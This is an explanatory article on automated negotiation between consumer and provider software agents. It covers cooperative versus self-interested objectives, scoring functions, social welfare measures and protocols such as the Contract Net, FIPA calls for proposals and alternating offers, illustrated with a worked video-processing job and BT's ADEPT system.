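# Automated negotiation between consumer and provider agents: cooperative and competitive strategies

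## What do consumer and provider agents negotiate about?

Automated negotiation is bargaining between computer programs that act for people or organisations. One program requests a service that the other can provide, and they exchange offers until they agree on terms or one withdraws. Computer scientists have built such programs since at least the 1990s, drawing on game theory, social psychology and artificial intelligence.

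*ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 1996), which describes a system for British Telecom (BT), counts a program as an agent if it does most of its work without direct human intervention, deals with other programs and people when it needs to, reacts to changes around it and takes the initiative. Such an agent usually has no authority over its peers, so if it wants another agent to do a job, it has to negotiate for that agent's consent. The consumer agent negotiates for the party that needs a service, and the provider agent for the party that supplies it (older papers call them client and server). Either may be cooperative, meaning it seeks the best joint result for all parties, or self-interested, meaning it seeks the best result for its own party.

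Sierra, Faratin and Jennings (1997), in *A Service-Oriented Negotiation Model between Autonomous Agents*, define a service as a piece of problem solving with a clear start and end, such as diagnosing a fault or allocating bandwidth for a video conference. Services break down into tasks. In Ojha (2012), *A Novel Service Oriented Model for Query Identification and Solution Development*, a job is a single task if at least one agent can finish it alone. Otherwise, the system splits it until some agent can handle each piece. A constraint is a condition that every deal must meet, such as a latest finishing time or a maximum budget.

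### The video job

Suppose a company needs a video processed and a firm with spare servers can do the work. The company would like the result within a day, and preferably within six hours, but faster work costs the firm more.

| | 24-hour delivery | 6-hour delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Worth to the consumer | $100 | $130 |
| Cost to the provider | $60 | $80 |
| Surplus | $40 | $50 |
| Prices both could accept | $60 to $100 | $80 to $130 |

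Utility measures how good an outcome is for one party, and here it can be expressed in dollars. The consumer's utility is what the finished video is worth to it minus the price, and the provider's is the price minus its cost. At $85 for 24-hour delivery, the consumer gains $15 and the provider gains $25.

If the talks fail, each side gets its disagreement outcome, which in this example is worth zero to both because the consumer has no video and has paid nothing, and the provider has done no work. The disagreement outcome determines each side's reservation value, the worst terms it would still accept. For 24-hour delivery, that is a price of $100 for the consumer and $60 for the provider. *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (2020), a literature review, similarly defines the reservation value as the least favourable proposal that still beats ending without an agreement. A better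 alternative changes the reservation value. If a second firm had already offered the consumer 24-hour delivery at $75, walking away would be worth $25 to the consumer, and the consumer agent should refuse to pay the first firm more than $75 for 24-hour delivery or $105 for six-hour delivery.

The surplus, the total gain from a deal, is the consumer's value minus the provider's cost, and the price only divides it between them. Delivery time changes the size of the surplus, because 6-hour delivery is worth $30 more to the consumer than 24-hour delivery and costs the provider only $20 more. A 24-hour deal at $80 gives each side $20, while a 6-hour deal at $105 gives each $25. The 24-hour deal is therefore not Pareto-optimal, meaning that one party could gain without harming the other. Two agents that negotiated only the price, with delivery fixed at 24 hours, would miss the extra $10 of surplus.

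### Quotes at British Telecom

Real services have many more terms than price and delivery time. The best-documented early case comes from ADEPT (Advanced Decision Environment for Process Tasks), a 1990s project whose partners included BT's laboratories and Queen Mary and Westfield College in London. Its researchers modelled how BT prepared a quote for a customer who wanted a telecommunications network.

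The sales department receives the request and passes it to the customer service division, which has an outside firm vet the customer. If the customer passes and an off-the-shelf product fits, a quote can go out at once. If no such product fits, the design department designs and costs a network. Before it does, the legal department checks that the request is lawful (sending unauthorised encrypted messages across France, for instance, was illegal), and surveyors visit the site if existing plans are missing or out of date. Sierra and colleagues gave each of these parties an agent.

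| Consumer agent | Provider agent | Service | Terms under negotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Customer service | The complete quote | Mainly time; also the number of requests and the form of the result |
| Customer service | Outside vetting firms | Vetting the customer | Price, penalty, quality, time |
| Customer service | Design | Designing and costing the network | Time, quality |
| Design | Legal | Checking legality | Time |
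| Design | Surveyors | Surveying the site | Price, time |

The design department is a provider in one row and a consumer in two others. Price comes first in the deal with outsiders but is missing from most deals between BT's own departments, where time is the scarce resource.

Sierra and colleagues call negotiation within one organisation generally cooperative and negotiation between organisations purely competitive. The label "cooperative" describes how the agents behave more than what they aim for. *Implementing a Business Process Management System Using ADEPT* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2000) describes a later prototype with nine agents, in which a customer-handling agent and the design department's agent hold what the researchers class as a cooperative negotiation. Each still rates offers only by its own department's preferences, and neither computes a joint gain. The design agent,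 as the only provider, bargains harder on the terms it cares about most. The prototype simplified the real process, which had 38 tasks and nine decision points, and BT's field trials were still only planned when the paper was published.

What the agents fill in, offer by offer, is a service-level agreement (SLA), a contract stating measurable service qualities and the penalty for missing them. The ADEPT researchers took its structure almost directly from the legal contracts that people at BT already used. It has ten items:

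1. the name of the service;
2. an identifier for the agreement;
3. the two agents involved;
4. the type of agreement, covering either one job or repeated jobs;
5. timing, meaning the longest a job may take and the period in which the agreement holds;
6. the volume, or how many times the consumer may call on the service in that period;
7. the price per job;
8. the penalty the provider owes for each violation;
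9. the information the consumer must supply;
10. the provider's policy for reporting results.

A sample contract in the 1996 paper lets customer service call on the design department whenever it needs to between 9:00 and 18:00, up to 35 times. Each job may take at most 320 minutes and costs 35, and the design department pays a penalty of 30 for each violation. A contract for the video job would need few changes. It would cover one job instead of 35 and set a maximum duration of 24 or six hours, a price, and a penalty for lateness. It would probably also need a line on picture quality, which is not among the template's ten items, but designers could add items when a service needs them.

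How much of this the agents can bargain over varies. In *Automated Negotiation*, Jennings, Parsons and colleagues start from the take-it-or-leave-it offer, which the other side can only accept or refuse. With more freedom, the agents can change the values in the contract. With more still, they can add items to it, as when a car salesman throws in a year's insurance to close a sale or the video firm offers subtitles.

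Consumer and provider agents bargain over items on which they want opposite things. The consumer wants a lower price, a faster job or a heavier penalty, and the provider wants the reverse. They cannot bargain over an item the provider is unable to supply. In the BT prototype, one vetting firm, Customer Check Ltd, could only report whether a customer's credit was acceptable, while BT's London office needed an estimated credit limit, so the firm's agent rejected the request at any price. They also have no need to bargain when both sides want the same thing. Sierra and colleagues borrow an example from Raiffa, whose work on negotiation underlies their model: a police union and a city hall discover in mid-negotiation that both want the police commissioner fired, so they agree on it at once and drop it from the list.

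### Scoring an offer

With several items in play, an agent needs a way to compare a cheap slow deal with a fast expensive one. The ADEPT agents use Raiffa's additive scoring function. The agent gives each item a score between 0 and 1, multiplies it by a weight for how much the item matters, and adds up the results:

V(x) = w₁V₁(x₁) + w₂V₂(x₂) + … + wₙVₙ(xₙ)

Here x is the proposed contract, x₁ to xₙ are the values of its n items, V₁ to Vₙ are the scores for those values, and the weights w₁ to wₙ sum to 1. Each agent has its own scores and weights. For an item with named grades, such as quality, *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, by Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, suggests giving each grade a score in the simplest case.

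In the BT design negotiation, the customer-handling agent can accept a price from 10 to 20, a volume from 2 to 7 and a penalty from 2 to 5, which it weights 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. It opens with the midpoint of each range, a price of 15, a volume of 4.5 and a penalty of 3.5, so it scores each value and the whole offer at 0.5. The design agent needs a price of at least 18, a volume of at most 3 and a penalty of at most 3. The prototype gives a score of −100 to any value outside an agent's range, and all three values are outside the design agent's ranges, so the offer's total for that agent is −100. The agents can agree only on a price between 18 and 20, with volume and penalty each between 2 and 3.

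The video job fits the same form. The consumer agent can score price from 0 at $130 to 1 at $60, and delivery as 0 for 24 hours and 1 for six. The $70 price range and the $30 gain from faster delivery give weights of 0.7 and 0.3. The 24-hour deal at $80 scores 0.50 and the 6-hour deal at $105 scores 0.55, so they rank in the same order as their dollar values of $20 and $25. Each extra dollar of utility adds 0.01 to the score.

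The example also shows a weakness in ADEPT's reservation values, which apply to each item separately even though the most the consumer should pay depends on the delivery time. An agent with a flat price limit of $130 could agree to 24-hour delivery at $120 and lose $20. The agent also needs a minimum total score. Here that minimum is 0.30, the score for either delivery time at the highest price worth paying for it.

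A weighted sum is also limited because each issue contributes to it regardless of the values of the others, as *Deep Learnable Strategy Templates for Multi-Issue Bilateral Negotiation* (2022) notes in its definition. It therefore cannot reflect that a penalty for lateness is probably worth more to a consumer who needs the video in six hours than to one who can wait a day. Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that non-linear functions could replace the weighted sum without changing the basic ideas of their model.

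### What neither side can see

No participant sees the whole table of dollar figures for the video job. The consumer agent knows $100 and $130, the provider agent knows $60 and $80, and each has good reason to keep its numbers private. If the provider agent learned that 6-hour delivery was worth $130 to the consumer, it could demand $129 and leave the consumer a gain of only $1. Likewise, if the consumer agent learned of the $80 cost, it could offer $81.

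Raiffa showed that two parties with additive scoring functions can compute a deal on the efficient frontier, the set of Pareto-optimal deals, but only if they disclose those functions. Sierra and colleagues regard disclosure as inappropriate in competitive settings, and they point out that nobody can optimise an unknown function. Their agents instead look for deals that the other side will accept and that score as high as possible for themselves. At the outset, the agents do not know whether any acceptable deal exists. If 6-hour delivery had been worth only $70 to the consumer, the two agents might have exchanged many offers before finding that no price suited both.

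Time limits the agents' bargaining in two ways. The service itself has to happen by a certain moment. Sierra and colleagues mention a video link that must be up at 16:00 because a conference starts then. The bargaining also has to be short enough to be worth the trouble, and a surplus of $40 or $50 doesn't justify much of it. The two limits interact, since if a consumer needs the video in six hours, every minute of haggling leaves the provider less time to do the work.

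Capacity matters to the provider. In *Autonomous Agents for Business Process Management*, Jennings, Norman and colleagues describe how an ADEPT provider agent checks a proposed contract against its schedule, including commitments that may follow from its other negotiations. The check returns accept, reject or revise, and a revise result includes another time when the work would probably fit. The result is only an estimate, because circumstances can change before the job.

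A full schedule can also raise the cost of a job, if cost includes, as it does for Ojha, the benefits an agent misses by not serving someone else. Suppose the 6-hour video job would force the firm to turn away other work worth $15 in profit. The job's cost then rises to $95 and its surplus falls from $50 to $35, so 24-hour delivery, with a surplus of $40, becomes the better deal for the two parties together. The consumer agent sees only a higher price for speed and can't tell whether the provider's servers are busy or its agent is holding out for more money.

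## What separates a cooperative agent from a self-interested one?

Whether a provider agent has any reason to hold out for more money depends on its objective. One formula covers the main possibilities:

score of a deal = a × own utility + b × the other party's utility

A self-interested agent has a = 1 and b = 0, so it ranks deals only by its own party's gain. A cooperative agent has a = b = 1, so it ranks them by the sum of both parties' gains.

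Suppose the provider agent in the video job would accept either 24-hour delivery at $65 or 6-hour delivery at $105. The 24-hour deal gives the consumer 35 and the provider 5, while the 6-hour deal gives each of them 25. A self-interested consumer agent picks the 24-hour deal because the consumer gets 35 instead of 25, while a cooperative one picks the 6-hour deal because the consumer and provider together get 50 instead of 40.

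Price has no effect on the cooperative agent's score, because it only divides the surplus. A cooperative provider agent therefore gains nothing by holding out for a higher price. Two cooperative agents that knew each other's figures would immediately agree on 6-hour delivery, but they would need some other rule to set the price.

The weights can also lie in between. *A Negotiating Strategy for a Hybrid Goal Function in Multilateral Negotiation* (Stern, Kraus and Sarne, 2022) describes an agent whose user sets a number β from 0 to 1. The agent maximises (1 − β) × its own utility + β × the average utility of all parties. With two parties, a = 1 − β/2 and b = β/2. At β = 1 both weights are one half, so the agent ranks deals as it would with a = b = 1. In the example above, such a consumer agent would score the 24-hour deal at 35 − 15β and the 6-hour deal at 25. It would switch to six hours once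 β passed two thirds, where the provider's utility counts half as much as the consumer's.

A self-interested agent, with b = 0, is indifferent to how its opponent fares. Such agents are also commonly called "competitive", which can suggest that they want their opponents to lose. An agent with a negative b would give up some of its own gain to make the other side worse off, but neither of the two standard objectives includes that.

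### Deals that nobody should refuse

Two tests for a deal are simpler than adding up the parties' utilities. A deal is individually rational if it gives every party at least as much as its disagreement outcome. *Automated Negotiation and Decision Making in Multiagent Environments* (Kraus, 2001) explains that self-interested agents reach only such deals because an agent that prefers opting out will opt out. A deal is Pareto-optimal if no party could gain without harming another.

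A deal can meet one condition but not the other. The 24-hour job at $80 is individually rational but not Pareto-optimal. The 6-hour job at $140 is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helps the consumer hurts the provider, but it is not individually rational, because the consumer loses $10. Six-hour delivery at any price from $80 to $130 meets both conditions, so the two companies still have to negotiate how to divide $50.

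Maximising the sum always leads to a Pareto-optimal deal, because if one party could gain without harm to the other, the sum could still rise. But the deal may not be individually rational. Suppose the video firm charges a fixed $78 for any job. Then 24-hour delivery gives the consumer 22 and the provider 18, while 6-hour delivery gives them 52 and −2. A cooperative provider agent would choose 6-hour delivery because the total is 50 instead of 40, even though its own firm would lose $2. A designer who wants to rule this out has to add individual rationality as a separate condition.

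### Three measures of social welfare

Kraus writes that when someone calls a negotiation successful, one has to ask "successful for whom?" Measures of social welfare answer for the parties as a group, and they can disagree. The most common are the sum of the utilities, the utility of the worst-off party, and the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities together. Suppose the price is fixed at $82:

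| At a price of $82 | 24-hour delivery | 6-hour delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer's utility | 18 | 48 |
| Provider's utility | 22 | 2 |
| Sum | 40 | 50 |
| Worst-off party's utility | 18 | 2 |
| Nash product | 396 | 96 |

Six-hour delivery has the higher sum, but 24-hour delivery does better on the other two measures. Both deals are individually rational and, at this price, Pareto-optimal, so these simpler tests don't show which is better.

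The conflict comes from the fixed price. If the consumer could add a side payment of $23, 6-hour delivery would give each party 25 and score highest on all three measures, with a sum of 50, a minimum of 25 and a product of 625. Parties cannot always make such payments. Most deals between BT's own departments, for example, included no price.

Researchers on software agents have mostly measured social welfare as the sum of the agents' utilities. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2006) observe that their field usually takes this measure for granted, while welfare economists compare several measures and pay particular attention to the worst-off party. The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition, a yearly contest that began in 2010, has scored agents on average social welfare as well as on their own utility since 2014, according to Stern and colleagues.

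Other measures suit some jobs better. Chevaleyre, Dunne and colleagues (2005), in *Multiagent resource allocation*, describe an Earth-observation satellite that several countries or companies pay for together, each wanting its own photographs taken. A schedule that maximised the total could leave one funder with almost nothing, so the model favours schedules in which the worst-off funder does as well as possible. The Nash product is a compromise between maximising the total and sharing it fairly. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) computes the best group outcome by both the sum and the product, and gives as a reason for the product that it keeps any player from ending up with nothing. The product can mislead when parties lose, since two losses of $5 give 25, the same as two gains of $5. The usual remedy is to measure each utility from the disagreement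 outcome and discard deals that are not individually rational.

A designer can also put fairness into the agent's own objective. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes agents with a "social value orientation", a target for how reward should be divided between the agent and others. One version works much like the weights a and b. Another penalises the agent when the actual division strays from the target. If the target were an equal split and the penalty heavy enough, a consumer agent of the second kind would turn down 6-hour delivery at $82, which gives it 48 and the provider 2, for a deal that gives it 18 and the provider 22, although this would lower both its own utility and the sum.

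### Can one party's utility be added to another's?

The sum of 50 is meaningful because both companies' utilities are in dollars. *Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) explains that if utilities express what each party is willing to pay, their sum is the economic surplus, and it makes sense to give an item to someone who values it at $100 rather than to someone who values it at $50. Otherwise, each party's utilities describe only its own preferences, on an arbitrary scale, since doubling them all would describe the same preferences.

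Rescaling one party's utilities can change which deal has the larger sum, but not which has the larger Nash product. Suppose a dollar is worth twice as much to a small video firm as to its large customer, and we double the provider's figures to reflect this. At $82, the sum becomes 62 for 24-hour delivery and 52 for 6-hour delivery, which reverses their ranking. The Nash products double to 792 and 192, so their order stays the same. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026), a study of how agents form groups, counts this as an advantage of the product, since a party cannot sway the result by reporting its utilities on a larger scale.

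Kenneth Arrow's theory of collective choice assumed that comparisons of welfare between people are meaningless, and Amartya Sen later worked out how much becomes possible as more of them are allowed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets out the kinds of comparison, and the three measures differ in which they need. The sum requires comparing gains and losses, to establish for example that the consumer's gain of 30 from faster delivery outweighs the provider's loss of 20. The worst-off party's utility requires comparing levels, so that a provider with 2 counts as worse off than a consumer with 18. The Nash product needs no comparison between the parties, only a fixed zero point for each party's utility, which the disagreement outcome supplies.

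Peitler's remedy is to put everyone on the same scale before adding, with each party's disagreement outcome counted as 0 and its best available deal as 1. If the only choices are the two deliveries at $82, the consumer's best is 48 and the provider's is 22. The 24-hour deal then scores 18/48 + 22/22, or about 1.38, and beats the 6-hour deal, which scores 48/48 + 2/22, or about 1.09. But if the parties could have chosen any individually rational price, each one's best would be 50. The 24-hour deal would then score 0.8 and the 6-hour deal 1.0, so the 6-hour deal would win. The ranking of two deals thus depends on what else was possible. Peitler accepts this, arguing that a person's best possible outcome is what makes the comparison meaningful. There is also a moral objection. In the Stanford entry's example, one person is content with a cheap diet and another only with caviar, and it is not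 obviously fair to count them as equally well off when each gets what they want.

Payment can sometimes settle the question without any comparison between people. Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, argue that if a change raises total welfare, those who gain should be able to compensate those who lose. In the video job, the consumer gains $30 from faster delivery and could pay the provider $25 for a loss of $20. Rasmusson and Janson conclude that if the gainers cannot pay enough, either welfare falls or no common measure exists. This goes too far, since people may also be unable to pay because they are poor. Someone then has to judge whose gain matters more. The economist Lionel Robbins's 1932 work encouraged economists to keep such judgements out of their science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic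 Justice*, he clarified in 1981 that he thought comparisons between people useful and necessary, and had only wanted to be clear that they involve values. Two companies bargaining over a video can reasonably use dollars, but the choice is harder for a public body that divides scarce services among households.

### Other meanings of "cooperative"

The word "cooperative" often describes an agent's manner rather than its objective. A provider agent can thank the consumer agent warmly and still ask $129 for the 6-hour job, and instructing a language model to be friendly or aggressive changes its tone but not necessarily what it is trying to get. Conceding quickly is also a matter of manner. A consumer agent that soon agrees to pay $95 for 24-hour delivery has been generous, but the surplus is still only $40.

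Elsewhere, "cooperative" describes negotiation in which the parties look for trades across several issues. Business writers call this integrative negotiation, as opposed to distributive negotiation, in which the parties divide a single thing such as money. A consumer agent that offers a higher price for faster delivery is negotiating integratively, and a purely self-interested agent has good reason to do the same whenever it gains more that way. Jonker and Treur (2001) use "cooperative" in this sense for a prototype that negotiates over cars, which they designed to protect both parties' privacy as far as possible. Agents that both wanted the best joint result would have little reason to hide their preferences from each other.

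"Cooperative" can also describe a situation in which the parties' interests overlap. Even when they negotiate only over price, their interests overlap somewhat, because any price between their reservation values is better for both than no deal. Adding delivery time to the negotiation increases the overlap. It doesn't change the agents' objectives, so two self-interested agents may share many interests and two cooperative agents may have nothing worth trading.

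### Guttman and Maes on shopping by auction

Much of the confusion comes from work on online shopping at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where Robert Guttman and Pattie Maes contrasted "competitive" price auctions with "cooperative" negotiation over many terms. Guttman's (1998) thesis, *Merchant Differentiation through Integrative Negotiation in Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, which Maes supervised, gives eight objections to selling complex goods such as laptops by auction.

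The main fault of auctions is that they focus on price, while shoppers also care about delivery, warranties and service, and merchants want to compete on these. Price-comparison tools had the same fault. The music shop CDnow blocked one of them, BargainFinder, presumably because the shop had invested in reviews and sound clips that the tool left out. Guttman also argues that auctions set a merchant against its own customers and so put repeat business at risk.

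The other objections concern how auctions work in practice. A retailer that runs its own auction controls the information and may abuse it. Ordinary shoppers cannot work out the best bid, and they usually can't return what they win. An auction may take days, during which a bidder cannot withdraw and buy elsewhere. Sellers can plant false bidders, and buyers can agree not to outbid each other. Finally, auctions are useful for discovering the price of a rare painting, but a retailer already knows roughly what a laptop costs to make. The retailer would also still have to decide how many laptops to auction and how often.

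The alternative was Tete-a-Tete, in which each shopper has a shopping agent and each merchant a sales agent. The shopper picks a profile such as "Budget Conscious", and the shopping agent sends the matching preferences to every relevant sales agent. The sales agents reply with configured offers that take account of their owners' wish for profit, and the shopping agent scores and ranks them. If the shopper narrows the acceptable delivery time from 3–21 days to 1–5 days, the sales agents revise, add or withdraw offers, and this continues until the shopper buys or leaves. The survey *Agent-mediated Electronic Commerce*, which Guttman and Maes wrote with Alexandros Moukas, says that these agents "cooperatively negotiate across multiple terms of a transaction". They cooperate in the sense that they look for trades, though each still works for its own side.

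The argument for negotiating over many issues is sound as far as it goes, because agents that discuss only price would miss the extra $10 in the video job. The case against auctions is weaker. Several objections apply to the rules that websites used in 1998, and a shop could change those by accepting returns or closing its auctions sooner. Auctions can also cover more than price. Rasmusson and Janson point to work from the same year by Vulkan and Jennings on auctions for goods with several dimensions.

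Guttman also acknowledged that there was little evidence. Tete-a-Tete covered only notebook computers, and its sales agents were demonstrations that partially represented real merchants. Nobody had yet run user studies or analysed the protocol with game theory, though Guttman suggested that it resembled a repeated, non-binding sealed-bid auction. The most serious weakness was that shopping agents revealed all their owners' preferences, including those about price, so a merchant could charge eager customers more. Guttman considered keeping the price preference secret, but sales agents could not then tailor their offers and would have to send every possible configuration, which is impractical for products with many options.

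### When agents share a goal

Early researchers in distributed artificial intelligence could give all their agents the cooperative objective, because one team built the whole system to perform one task. Rasmusson and Janson note that in such a system, each agent succeeds when total welfare is high. Even agents that trade with each other may be cooperative. In many "computational economies" of the 1990s, the agents followed a bidding rule that the designer had chosen to allocate resources well, and they never tried to gain by bidding differently.

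Rasmusson and Janson argue that designers of an open system, where anyone may bring an agent, cannot count on agents to cooperate. If people can build their own agents, they will build self-interested ones. Given a choice between an agent that works for them and one that works for others at their expense, they will choose the first. If only the second kind is available, they will use it only for tasks where having no agent would be worse. Strangers also have no agreed way to measure whose goal matters more, so markets usually let the highest bidder win.

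Rasmusson and Janson give the example of a traveller who has booked the last room in a hotel when someone else says they want it more. A fully cooperative agent would give up the room, which few travellers would want. It would also subsidise other customers, who would no longer need to bid against it. Castelfranchi and Conte had objected that such reasoning ignores the happiness people get from helping. Rasmusson and Janson reply that without an absolute scale for happiness, nobody can say that one person's pleasure outweighs another's disappointment.

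The reply does not fully answer the objection. An owner who enjoys helping, or has a duty to, can tell an agent to count other people's utility without solving the measurement problem for everyone. Stern and colleagues give the example of a charity that creates jobs for people in poverty. The applicants bargain for the best terms they can get, while the charity wants the applicants as a group to do well. The argument about open systems shows that a designer cannot assume other people's agents have such motives, but it does not show that nobody has them.

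A shared goal is much more plausible within a single organisation. If the company that needs the video and the firm that processes it were two divisions of one business, the price would only move money between their accounts, and the business would gain the whole surplus. Its owner would want both agents to choose six hours. Common ownership doesn't guarantee a shared goal, though. At BT, each department's agent rated offers by its own department's preferences. Rasmusson and Janson add that individual workers have their own interests, which their agents represent, even if the workers share an employer.

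The hardest case is a mix of cooperative and self-interested agents. Stern and colleagues note that agents with a common goal have no reason to hide information, but once some agents may be self-interested, a declared preference may be a lie meant to win a better deal. *Emergent Communication through Negotiation* (2018) describes agents trained on joint reward as both the easiest for selfish agents to exploit and the best partners for one another. In the video job, a consumer agent with a = b = 1 that meets a self-interested provider agent would accept $130 for 6-hour delivery, or even $200, because the sum is still 50. Between two divisions of one business, the payment would be an accounting entry, but between two companies, a consumer paying $200 would be $70 worse off than if it had never negotiated.

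## What protocols can the agents follow?

The protocol is the set of rules for the exchange, and a consumer agent with the right objective can still get a poor deal if those rules favour the provider. Faratin, Sierra and colleagues, in *Designing Responsive and Deliberative Automated Negotiators*, describe it as the rule of "who can say what and when". For example, a protocol may require each new offer to improve on the last, while each agent privately decides how much to improve its offer as part of its strategy. Pittl, Mach and Schikuta (2025), in *A Survey on Bilateral Multi-Round Cloud-SLA Negotiation Strategies*, cite work that instead treats the protocol as one component of the strategy.

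Faratin and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that agents have unlimited computing power and full knowledge of each other. Agents with both could work out a deal at once and would hardly need a protocol. Real agents have to exchange messages, and the protocol affects who sets the terms, what each side gives away, how many messages a deal takes and whether agents benefit from lying.

### The Contract Net

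The Contract Net began as a way to share work among computers. In *The Contract Net Protocol*, Smith (1980) simulated a network of sensors and processors that mapped vehicle traffic over a large area. The protocol has no central controller to assign tasks. A computer with a task, called the manager, must find a suitable idle computer, called the contractor, to do it. A contractor can split its task and become the manager of the parts.

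In the video job, the consumer agent is the manager, and several provider agents may bid.

| Message | Sender | Contents for the video job |
|---|---|---|
| Task announcement | Consumer agent | A short description of the job; who may bid, such as firms with enough free servers; what a bid must state; the deadline for bids |
| Bid | Each interested provider agent | For example, $100 for 6-hour delivery or $78 for 24-hour delivery |
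| Award | Consumer agent | The chosen delivery time and the video file |
| Report | Winning provider agent | The finished video |

Suppose a second firm bids $75 for 24-hour delivery and cannot work faster. The consumer would gain $30 from the first firm's 6-hour bid, $22 from its 24-hour bid and $25 from the second firm's bid, so it awards the first firm the 6-hour job. If the announcement had asked only for 24-hour prices, the second firm would have won and the consumer would have gained $5 less. The consumer agent therefore has to consider which terms could create value before it receives any bids.

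In Smith's protocol, the manager can award the contract as soon as a satisfactory bid arrives. If the deadline passes without one, it can take the best bid it has or announce the task again, either immediately or after a wait. During the work, the contractor can send interim reports, and the manager can terminate the contract.

The bids in the simulation contained no prices. One sensor station gave its position and listed three sensors, and the manager awarded it a contract to use two of them. Managers wanted sensors of various types spread across their area, while stations wanted the nearest manager to avoid communication problems. A station held back its bid until just before the deadline of the nearest manager so far, in case a closer one made an announcement. Smith counts this as negotiation because each side judges the other by its own criteria and both must choose each other to form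 a contract.

Competing firms have a reason to exaggerate, unlike the stations, which all belonged to one system. When bids include prices, the Contract Net works much like a sealed-bid auction, in which each bidder names a price without seeing the others'. The consumer agent writes the announcement and picks the winner, but it has little power if only one firm bids. A video firm without rivals could ask for nearly all that the job is worth to the consumer, but would probably lose the job at that price if another firm could do the same work for $90.

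The consumer agent reveals what it needs but not what it would pay. Each provider agent reveals a price, which may be well above its cost. Smith also added replies that let a provider explain that it has not bid because it is busy, is ineligible, or ranks the task too low. These replies help the consumer agent decide whether to wait or relax its requirements. They are less reliable among self-interested agents, because a firm with idle servers could claim to be busy and offer to make room in return for a surcharge.

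Smith was trying to save messages. If the consumer agent can broadcast its announcement and five firms bid, the whole job takes eight messages: one announcement, five bids, one award and one report. The consumer agent does not notify losing bidders, because Smith judged that doing so would greatly increase traffic and would save time only on contracts awarded before the deadline. A manager that already knows which contractor it wants can skip the bidding and send a directed award, which the contractor may refuse. In a very busy network, idle computers can instead advertise themselves to managers.

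Bids are binding, and a contractor may have several outstanding at once, so it can win more work than it expected. Smith's contractors queue the extra awards. Letting contractors refuse awards would add at least one message per contract. The queue would suit a firm with several 24-hour jobs, but a firm that won two 6-hour jobs with servers for only one would finish the second late.

### Calls for proposals under FIPA

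The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) turned the Contract Net into a standard for agents from different makers. FIPA (2002) keeps Smith's basic order of steps but adds a message telling every bidder whether its proposal was accepted. The consumer agent sends a call for proposals, and each provider agent must propose terms or refuse. After the deadline, the consumer agent accepts one proposal, several or none. Each winner later reports whether it finished or failed.

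With five firms that all make proposals, this takes 16 messages if the consumer agent writes to each firm separately: five calls, five proposals, five answers and one report. Smith's version would need 12 without a broadcast. The losing firms learn from the four extra messages that they can offer their servers to someone else, which is worth far more to a business than avoiding four short messages.

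The FIPA standard is also stricter about deadlines. Smith allowed for late bids, reasoning that at worst the manager would make a poorer choice. Under FIPA, the consumer agent automatically rejects a late proposal and gives lateness as the reason. The deadline keeps the consumer agent from waiting forever for a firm that never answers.

The commitment rules favour the consumer. A proposal binds the provider once the consumer agent accepts it, while a call for proposals doesn't oblige the consumer to buy anything. The consumer agent may also cancel at any point, after which the two sides are supposed to end the job in a way acceptable to both. FIPA doesn't specify the effects of cancelling, so no rule sets what a firm is owed if it has already spent three hours on the video. A provider that fails only has to send a failure message. A selfish provider agent could therefore bid for ten jobs,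 do the two most profitable and report failure on the rest, unless the contract includes penalties. Rules for paying to leave a contract, known as decommitment, matter most when a job depends on several providers.

FIPA's iterated Contract Net allows further rounds of bidding. Suppose three firms ask $100, $104 and $115 for 6-hour delivery. The consumer agent can reject the firm asking $115 and send the other two a revised call for 6-hour delivery at no more than $95. A firm with a cost of $80 can meet that price, but one with a cost of $98 will refuse. If all the remaining firms refuse, the process ends without a deal.

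The extra round gives the consumer agent more power by letting it push prices down after seeing the first bids. The agent can also tell the other providers about a rival's low bid, and no rule forbids inventing one. Provider agents that expect a second round have a reason to raise their opening bids, which may cancel part of the consumer's gain.

Software for these protocols keeps the rules separate from the agents' decisions. JADE, a Java toolkit for building agents, has a class called *ContractNetInitiator* that handles the consumer agent's side of the exchange. Programmers write the methods that respond to incoming messages and the code that decides whether $100 is a good price. They can start another round with a single command.

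### Alternating offers

In the Contract Net, provider agents make proposals and the consumer agent chooses among them. Under alternating offers, one agent makes an offer, and the other accepts it, makes a counter-offer or withdraws. Faratin and colleagues add a first stage in which the agents agree on a deadline and the issues to negotiate. An agent can accept only the other side's latest offer.

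The video job might go like this:

1. The consumer agent offers $65 for 24-hour delivery.
2. The provider agent asks $120 for 6-hour delivery.
3. The consumer agent offers $90 for 6-hour delivery.
4. The provider agent asks $110.
5. The consumer agent offers $100.
6. The provider agent accepts.

The consumer gains $30 and the provider $20. The negotiation took six messages with one firm. With five firms it would take 30 messages, and the consumer agent would have to avoid accepting two offers.

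The consumer agent can start by proposing a cheap, slow job, learn that the firm would rather sell a fast one, and change its offer. Faratin and colleagues also let agents add or remove issues during the negotiation. In their telecommunications example, a service provider starts by discussing only bandwidth, and the network provider adds packet loss, the share of data that goes missing. Agents cannot remove essential issues such as price.

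Each offer reveals information about the side that makes it. If the consumer agent offers $100 for 6-hour delivery, the provider agent can infer that the job is worth at least $100 to the consumer, assuming the consumer agent wouldn't offer to make a loss. Similarly, an asking price of $110 implies that the provider's cost is at most $110. The rules do not require honesty, and an agent may reject an offer it likes in the hope of a better one. If the other side then withdraws, both lose the deal.

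Bargaining power depends on timing. If the provider agent makes the last offer allowed before the deadline, it can ask $129, and the consumer agent can only accept or leave. An agent that can wait has a similar advantage over one whose video must be ready tonight. Bargaining theory describes what fully rational agents would offer under these rules. Faratin and colleagues note that the protocol cannot guarantee in general that a negotiation will end, because agents may keep exchanging offers, but in practice the deadline ends it.

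Researchers on cloud computing often call this kind of exchange a bazaar. Pittl and colleagues describe it as a market in which consumers and providers exchange offers until they agree or reject them all. They add that computers have long negotiated over simpler matters. For example, two machines setting up a direct link with the Point-to-Point Protocol can negotiate network settings automatically, without considering price or cost.

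### Monotonic concession and the Zeuthen rule

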